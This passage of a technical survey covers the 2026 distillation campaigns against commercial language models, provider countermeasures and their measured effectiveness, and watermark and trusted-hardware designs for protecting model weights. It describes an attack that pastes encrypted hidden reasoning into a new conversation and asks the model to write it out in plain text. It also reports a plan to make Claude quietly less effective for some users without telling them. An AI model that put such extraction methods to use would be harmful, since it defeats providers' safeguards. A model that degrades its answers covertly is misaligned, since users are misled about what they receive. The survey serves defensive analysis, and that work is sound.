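The extraction attacks described so far were experiments, but in 2026 companies that sell large language models published accounts accusing rivals of copying their models on a large scale. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry association, notes that developers who have permission to distil a model can train on its internal values as well as its replies, while those without permission often rely on covert or indirect access.

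### The campaigns

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three campaigns to distill the company's Claude models. Anthropic attributes the campaigns to three Chinese AI companies, which it says used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, and grading answers for use in training |
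| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | reasoning, tool use, coding, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding and tool use |

The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, so a cap of 100,000 queries per customer, like the one Atli and colleagues considered, would probably have made little difference. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers.

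Other providers have reported similar activity. Google found that a single campaign had sent its Gemini model over 100,000 requests, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, which names DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens from US models since at least late 2024, and that Moonshot used replies from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model.

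Later that month, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described attempts to extract its models' hidden reasoning. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), OpenAI traced the first activity to 1 July. OpenAI counted 16,000 requests from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, about four each. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the campaign.

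### Tracing requests to a company

Any customer might ask Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Anthropic says the pattern becomes clear when hundreds of accounts send variations of that request tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

The provider then has to link the accounts. Those that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. Anthropic used network addresses and request metadata to identify the company behind the accounts. It says the metadata led to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic also compared the timing of requests with the company's public product plans. It detected that campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model, MiniMax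 redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

Shared payments and timing show that someone ran the accounts together, but the operator could be a reseller with several customers. Metadata that points to named employees is stronger evidence, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. But Anthropic hasn't published the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attribution. OpenAI disclosed even less. It blamed a "core cluster" of the July activity on people working for Moonshot, without citing technical evidence, and told CyberScoop it was withholding further information for security reasons.

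### Denials and doubts

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the US allegations on 9 September. According to eSecurity Planet, the ministry said the allegations lacked factual and legal grounds and called distillation a widely used, neutral technique. The accused companies appear not to have replied publicly to the 2026 accusations. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, note that an earlier paper by DeepSeek's researchers in *Nature* rebutted similar allegations from early 2025.

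Some details in the US advisory are inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek copied GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But those two models came out in August and September 2025, long after R1's release early that year, so they could only have contributed to later versions. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI has released for free.

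The agencies also call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but the number of replies a company collects doesn't show how much those replies improved its models. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a newsletter post on Anthropic's accusations, treats the size of that benefit as the central question.

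Javaheri and colleagues measured the benefit of learning from a stronger model for five small models on mathematics problems. Some versions were trained only by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each problem many times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Others first learned from a stronger model's worked solutions. This first step raised the final accuracy by 6.2 percentage points for a Llama model and 6.8 for a Gemma model, but by only 0.5 to 1.3 for three Qwen models. The two that gained most had been the weakest at the start. None of the models had more than three billion weights, so the results don't show how much the Chinese companies' far larger models gained. They do suggest that a small campaign can be useful, because there were only about 8,000 worked solutions.

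### Account checks and altered answers

Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters used most. It also shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. The US agencies advise providers to watch for new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage and for subscriptions with unusually heavy use.

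OpenAI looks for links between accounts and closes whole groups at once. It closes thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Since 20 November, its terms have also barred customers from using its models to grade or select training data for a competing model, and resellers of direct access need its approval. The effect of bans may not last, though. The online journal Just Security reports that within hours, new accounts replaced the ones Anthropic had banned.

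The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected copiers so that the answers are less useful for training. But they report that copiers test the quality of replies to detect such countermeasures. An honest customer wrongly suspected of copying would also get worse answers without knowing why.

Anthropic has announced a related measure for people who use Claude to develop competing models. The software developer Willison (2026) quotes the company as saying it would make Claude Fable 5 less effective for such work without telling the user, and that it expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Its interventions against suspected distillation, however, would be visible.

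Neither Anthropic's February list of responses nor the agencies' three immediate recommendations includes a watermark or a TEE. Anthropic mentions "behavioral fingerprinting", but it uses the term for recognising patterns in customers' traffic, not for finding marks in a suspect model. A TEE doesn't restrict what customers can ask. A text watermark that a model inherits from its training data would be harder to detect if the model was trained on replies from several providers, as the agencies say some of the distilled models were.

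### Why providers hide a model's reasoning

Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning contains steps that the final answer leaves out, which makes it valuable training material. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google therefore show users only a summary of the reasoning.

The people behind the July campaign tried to get around this. OpenAI's service returns the model's full reasoning in encrypted form. They copied it into a new conversation and asked the model to write it out in plain text. OpenAI says they didn't break the encryption itself, and that it has since fixed the flaw. Javaheri and colleagues used a similar method on GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 through Microsoft's Azure cloud, which was still vulnerable at the time. A provider that sells its model through several platforms has to fix such a flaw on all of them.

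OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, includes an experiment on how much hiding a model's reasoning helps. A model of the same class as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship at the time of the September report, did programming and defensive security tasks. One copy of a second model then learned from summaries of the first model's reasoning, and another copy learned from the full text. Both copies then went through a short period of reinforcement learning. 日本時事新聞 gives their scores, in per cent, on two security tests.

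| Test | Stage | Learned from summaries | Learned from full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | before reinforcement learning | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| ExploitBench | after | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| SEC-bench Pro | before reinforcement learning | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro | after | 30.6 | 38.4 |

In these tests, the models could use about 520,000 tokens of reasoning. When they could use only about 16,000, the result on ExploitBench after reinforcement learning reversed, and the model trained on summaries scored 18.0% while the one trained on full reasoning scored 13.6%. The advantage of training on full reasoning therefore depends on how much reasoning the copy can do on a problem.

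### What OpenAI's figures measure

OpenAI now trains its models to refuse requests for their hidden reasoning. Separate programs check requests for attempts to extract this reasoning, and check the model's replies and the data it sends to external tools for leaks. The service also ties each piece of reasoning to its conversation and discards the reasoning if someone changes an earlier message.

OpenAI tested these defences by having six AI models attack them. The models saw only what an ordinary user sees and adjusted their approach after each response. The table shows the average share of attacks that succeeded.

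| Target of the attack | GPT-6 Astra, original defences | GPT-6.2 Astra, new defences |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning behind an earlier question | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning behind the current question | 22.9% | 0.9% |

At these rates, 16,000 attacks on earlier reasoning would have succeeded about 8,640 times against the old defences and 32 times against the new ones. But both the model and its defences changed between the two tests, so the figures don't show how much the defences alone contributed to the drop. They also cover only attempts to extract exact reasoning, and a rival can still train on the answers and summaries. OpenAI hasn't said how often the new defences block honest requests.

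In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that early evidence from actual use suggested its new methods had cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) gives the same range as a 10- to 100-fold fall in extracted reasoning tokens. According to 日本時事新聞, the estimate covers Anthropic's own platform, so it would miss copiers who use other cloud services. It also can't include extraction that Anthropic fails to notice. Anthropic says it mistakenly blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, and it charges for blocked requests.

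The protections cause other problems for honest developers. Many shorten or edit a conversation's history to save money, but with OpenAI's new models this discards the later reasoning. The model then has to redo it, which takes longer, costs more and can make its answers worse. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, argues against hiding the reasoning at all, because users pay for those tokens and the reasoning often contains the first sign that an automated process has gone wrong.

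### When the copier adds reinforcement learning

Hiding the reasoning works only if the summaries and answers are much less useful to a copier than the full reasoning. Javaheri and colleagues argue that earlier studies overestimated such defences because they tested the surrogate immediately after distillation, whereas a capable copier would continue training it with reinforcement learning.

The main experiment used an open model as the source, so its full reasoning was available for comparison. One version of a Llama model with three billion weights learned from that reasoning. Another version learned from reconstructions, made by having one model summarise the reasoning and a weak model expand each summary into a plausible full solution. Both versions then went through the same reinforcement learning. The table gives their accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems, of which GSM8K is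 the easiest.

| Training | Minerva | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 17.3% | 14.8% | 40.7% |
| Full reasoning first | 23.6% | 19.4% | 48.7% |
| Expanded summaries first | 22.5% | 21.0% | 36.7% |

Training on the expanded summaries worked about as well as training on the full reasoning on the two harder sets, but on GSM8K the model scored lower than it did without distillation. A second round of distillation and reinforcement learning recovered that loss, but the model trained on summaries then scored about two points below the one trained on full reasoning on the harder sets.

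Solutions that the weak model wrote without the summaries gave no benefit, so the useful information came from the summaries. Unexpanded summaries gave no lasting benefit either. This may explain why OpenAI found a larger advantage for full reasoning. Its experiment apparently used the summaries without expanding them, which a determined copier wouldn't do.

The attack gave similar results with replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. Javaheri and colleagues also tried it on Gemini Flash 3.6 but had no full reasoning for comparison, because Google had already blocked extraction of that reasoning. All these experiments used small surrogates and mathematics problems. With Qwen surrogates, distillation from either full reasoning or expanded summaries made no difference to the final result.

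The same paper tests antidistillation sampling, which changes a model's word choices to make its replies less useful as training material. This also makes the replies themselves worse. The table shows the average accuracy of a small Qwen surrogate on the three sets of problems.

| Replies used for distillation | After distillation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 40.3% |
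| Unaltered | 38.0% | 40.6% |
| Altered, source 10% less accurate | 34.9% | 40.8% |
| Altered, source 30% less accurate | 30.7% | 41.3% |
| Altered, source 86% less accurate | 13.1% | 34.3% |

Reinforcement learning removed the damage from the two milder settings, but unaltered replies had raised the final average by only 0.3 points, so the defence had almost no benefit to remove. A Llama surrogate is a better test, because distillation from unaltered replies raised its final accuracy from 24.3% to 27.9%. When the defence made the source 10% less accurate, the surrogate reached only 22.3%, which is lower than without distillation. Immediately after distillation, the altered replies had lowered its accuracy by just 1.4 points, so in this case reinforcement learning made the defence look stronger. The paper's title is therefore too sweeping for antidistillation sampling, though few providers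 would accept a 10% loss of accuracy for every customer.

Javaheri and colleagues think defences applied to single replies will generally fail, because a researcher and a copier may need the same information. They recommend judging related requests together, but note that existing methods seem to recognise most campaigns only afterwards. OpenAI took four weeks to stop the July campaign.

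## Using watermarks and trusted hardware together

An owner can watermark a model and run it in a TEE, so that if the TEE fails to prevent copying, the watermark may still identify the copy. Some designs also use the TEE for tasks other than hiding the weights, such as checking the watermark or counting queries.

### A device that checks for the mark

*DeepAttest* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2019) is meant for a company that sells hardware for running neural networks and wants the hardware to run only approved models. The company embeds a watermark in the weights of each approved model, and a TEE in the device checks for the watermark.

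The mark is a relative of Uchida's weight watermark. The company gives each device its own code and writes the bits as b₁, b₂ and so on, with +1 for a 1 and −1 for a 0. It then combines them with secret lists of numbers u₁, u₂, …, which have length one and are perpendicular to each other:

f = b₁u₁ + b₂u₂ + …

The company fine-tunes the model with a penalty on the difference between f and Xw, where w is the marked layer's averaged weights and X is a secret matrix. To read a bit, the TEE takes the dot product of Xw and the matching list. If u₁ is (0.6, 0.8), u₂ is (0.8, −0.6) and the code is 10, then f is (−0.2, 1.4). Its dot product with u₁ is 1 and with u₂ is −1, so the TEE reads 10.

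The check on the device works as follows:

1. It starts when someone launches a model, when the operating system reports a change to the model's memory, or when a trusted timer runs out.
2. The device pauses the model and copies the marked layers into the TEE.
3. The TEE reads the code and compares it with the one in its protected memory.
4. If every bit matches, the model runs. A single wrong bit stops it.

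The company wants this mark to break when the model is changed, whereas an ownership watermark should survive changes. Removing the mark is pointless on the device because the model would no longer run there.

With one check per 100 images, the delay per image rose by an average of 7.2% on a computer with SGX. Accuracy changed by less than 0.2 percentage points. Running the whole model in SGX was about 12 times slower than running it unprotected on the same processor. Chen and colleagues simulated a GPU with a TEE because none existed yet, and the check added 4.4% to the delay. When an ordinary GPU ran the model and SGX did the checking, the delay rose by 15.7% and 19.1% for two ImageNet classifiers.

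DeepAttest is meant to catch swapped models, forged marks and altered weights. It reads only the marked layers, which held 10% to 13% of the weights in the tests, so an attacker who alters other weights can pass the check. To make this harder, the company shuffles the weights in memory. If a tenth of the weights are marked, an attacker who overwrites more than 4% of the memory escapes detection at most 10% of the time, but smaller changes are more likely to go unnoticed. A digital signature on the whole model file would expose any change, and adding one wouldn't require retraining the model.

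The larger gap is that the weights stay in ordinary memory, so the device's owner can copy them and run them on any machine that doesn't make the check. The copy would still contain the device's code, which could help the company trace the leak. But DeepAttest averages a layer's filters, as Uchida's scheme does, so weight shifting would probably erase the code once the copy was on another machine.

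### The same check for language models

*AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) adapted the idea to language models with up to 15 billion weights on an Arm processor. After every 100 tokens, the TEE picks a few layers at random and checks their activations for a watermark. These checks made generation 8% to 9% slower on average, whereas running the whole model inside the TEE made it 473% to 626% slower.

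For Qwen3-8B, each check covers 4 of the model's 36 layers. If an attacker alters four layers, there is a 61% chance that one check misses all of them and a 0.7% chance that ten checks in a row do. By the same formula, an attacker who alters one layer has a 31% chance of passing ten checks.

A device could also give the TEE the approved model during the check and run a different one for the user. AttestLLM relies on the operating system and the hypervisor to confirm that the two models are the same, and it assumes that the operating system is trustworthy. That assumption may hold when a reseller loads a different model onto new phones, but it is less safe when an owner has taken control of the phone's operating system.

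### MLCapsule: an API on the customer's own machine

*MLCapsule* (Hanzlik, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) hides the weights and is also designed to limit what customers can do with the answers. The whole model runs in SGX on the customer's computer, so the customer's data stay private and the model works offline.

The customer downloads the enclave's program and can inspect it. After checking an attestation, the owner sends the weights to the enclave, which encrypts them with a key that only the same program on the same processor can recover. The encrypted file stays on the customer's disk.

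The enclave had only about 90 MB of usable memory, so MLCapsule handles one layer at a time. It copies in that layer's encrypted weights, decrypts them, computes the layer's output and frees the memory. One large layer needed 64 MB for its weights and another 64 MB for the encrypted copy. This exceeded the limit, and the layer took a second to run. Decrypting the weights in 2 MB pieces cut the time to 0.097 seconds.

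| Model | Without SGX | MLCapsule | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 736 ms | 1,145 ms | 1.55 times |
| MobileNet | 197 ms | 427 ms | 2.16 times |

Both columns come from the same processor.

Hanzlik and colleagues prove that a customer with the enclave learns no more about the model than a customer of an ordinary API, if the encryption holds and nobody can forge an attestation. They acknowledge that the proof doesn't cover side channels or model extraction through queries. MLCapsule therefore needs extra defences against extraction, which run inside the enclave so that the customer can't switch them off.

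### Counting queries inside the enclave

In the simplest of these defences, the enclave counts queries and stops answering when the customer has used up the number they paid for. It has to store the encrypted count on the customer's disk. The customer can't edit the file but can save a copy, use up the queries and put the old file back. To prevent this, the enclave needs a hardware counter that can't go backwards, or other machines that track the latest version.

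MLCapsule can also run PRADA, a program that looks for signs of extraction. PRADA keeps a collection of past queries and adds a new one only if it differs enough from those already in it. An honest customer's collection grows steadily, while the artificial queries in some extraction attacks resemble one another and add little. PRADA compares each new query with the whole collection, which took 38 milliseconds for CIFAR-sized images with 3,000 stored. For road-sign images of 215 by 215 pixels it took 2.2 seconds, about twice as long as VGG-16 needed to classify an image.

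Neither defence stops customers who cooperate. If each customer is limited to 5,000 queries, twelve of them can pool 60,000 answers, as many as Knockoff Nets used in its main tests. If the limit renews every month, one customer can collect the same number in a year. PRADA would probably miss this too, because Knockoff Nets sends ordinary photographs, which differ from one another about as much as an honest customer's do.

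An API provider can look for links between accounts, as Anthropic did, but an offline enclave receives only its own customer's queries. Hanzlik and colleagues point out that each enclave belongs to a known person and takes some effort to set up, so an owner can identify and expel a customer who attacks the model. But the owner must first learn of the attack, and an enclave that never reconnects can stop answering queries but cannot report the attack.

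A watermark that survives extraction could help where these limits fail. DAWN would be hard to use here because the owner has to keep the trigger pictures, and MLCapsule promises that customers' pictures never leave their machines. An entangled watermark avoids this problem because the owner can train it into the model before encrypting the weights. However, the removal attacks described earlier would still work on the surrogate.

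### Proving which model a service runs

An attestation normally identifies a program, but that program can also hash the weights it has loaded and include the hash in the signed statement. Anyone who knows the source model's hash can then verify that a service runs exactly that model. Unlike a watermark test, this comparison practically never matches an unrelated model by chance.

Such proof is useful to someone who wants to give it, such as a licensed reseller showing customers that they are getting the model they paid for. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026) recommends complementing watermarks with signed model files, saved versions and audit logs. An accused developer could use these records to show how a model was developed.

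A thief has no reason to publish an attestation that identifies stolen weights, and as long as few services offer attestations, not offering one looks normal. Even if a contract or court required one, the thief could change a single weight, which would change the model's hash but barely affect its behaviour. The owner therefore still needs a watermark to recognise altered copies, because the hash identifies only exact ones.

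A judge could have a service use trusted hardware to attest to the hash of the model it runs, then test a model with that hash for the watermark. This would stop a thief from giving the judge a model without the watermark while serving customers the stolen one, unless the thief had a stolen attestation key.

Trusted hardware can also work against the model's owner. A thief who runs a stolen model in a TEE on a rented machine hides its weights from the cloud provider, so the provider can't help the owner look for a watermark in them. The owner then has to rely on a watermark in the model's behaviour or persuade a court to order disclosure of the weights.

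### Sending weights to customers in 2026

Some customers now want to run a valuable model on machines they control, for example to keep their data within national borders. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the Weight Custody Manifest, which the confidential-computing company OPAQUE has proposed for this situation. The manifest lets a model's developer sign a list of conditions that a machine must meet before it can decrypt the weights.

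The procedure is a standardised form of the key release described earlier, and the conditions can require an attestation from the GPU as well as the processor. The developer can later withdraw access but can't recall weights that have already leaked.

OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. The public demonstration, however, runs the key server and the protected program in one ordinary process, with invented attestations and a placeholder key. The 91 public tests use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. Passing them shows that the software implements its rules correctly, but a developer still has to test the machine that will hold the weights.

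The manifest also can't detect when an attacker uses an attestation key extracted from a chip. It controls only decryption, so a developer who wants to trace a leaked copy still has to mark each customer's weights before encrypting them.

For the same setting, Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (Lahiri, 2026) also recommends verifying systems, software and AI assets before releasing models, credentials or sensitive data to them.

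### When protections interfere

Running a model in a TEE doesn't change its weights, so it can't damage a watermark. Szyller and Asokan (2022), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, combined 100 watermark triggers with two common protections that do change the weights. Differentially private training protects the people in the data by capping each example's influence on the weights and adding noise. Adversarial training makes a model more resistant to adversarial examples.

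The table gives the share of triggers that the model answered as intended, and the accuracy on adversarial examples after adversarial training.

| Data | Triggers, watermark alone | Triggers, with differential privacy | Adversarial accuracy, no watermark | Adversarial accuracy, with watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 97% | 36% | 95% | 88% |
| Clothing | 99% | 30% | 69% | 51% |
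| CIFAR-10 | 97% | 12% | 82% | 65% |

Differential privacy damages the watermark because a model has to memorise the triggers, which differential privacy is designed to prevent. For digits and clothing, 30 matches out of 100 are still strong evidence of copying if innocent models match at random. But the watermark starts much closer to the threshold, so a thief has less of it to remove. The CIFAR-10 watermark's match rate is close to guessing, but differential privacy also cut that model's accuracy to 38%, so few people would want to steal it.

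When watermarking was combined with adversarial training, the watermark remained but the model became less resistant to adversarial examples. Szyller and Asokan suspect that the network represents the watermark's randomly labelled triggers close to ordinary images, which gives an attacker a nearby wrong label to aim for.

They also tried training on the triggers separately, without the other protection. With differential privacy, this restored the watermark to 97% for digits, 99% for clothing and 67% for CIFAR-10. But it also weakens the formal privacy guarantee, which assumes that every weight update follows the private method, though the triggers may contain nothing private. With adversarial training, this barely helped. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on adversarial examples rose from 65% to 69%, but the watermark fell from 97% to 90%.

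*Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) presents a way to predict such conflicts without training every combination. The method checks whether a later protection repairs a weakness that an earlier one relies on, such as the backdoor used by a trigger watermark, and whether it overwrites the earlier one's changes. It predicted the outcome with 90% accuracy for eight combinations from earlier research and 86% for 30 new ones. A simpler rule, which approves any protections applied at different stages of development, had an accuracy of 40% and 36%.

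In their summary, adversarial training suppresses trigger watermarks, but in the measurements above, the watermark stayed intact and the model's resistance to adversarial examples fell. The two protections conflict either way, but an owner needs to know which one will fail. Duddu and colleagues also cite an exception in which both protections remain effective when the triggers are adversarial examples with larger changes than the training defends against.

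Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Landseer*, tested more than 700 combinations built from 11 defences on CIFAR-10 and found that applying two defences in a different order can change the result, even when both belong to the same stage. An owner who adds another protection to a watermarked model should therefore test the watermark again in the finished model.
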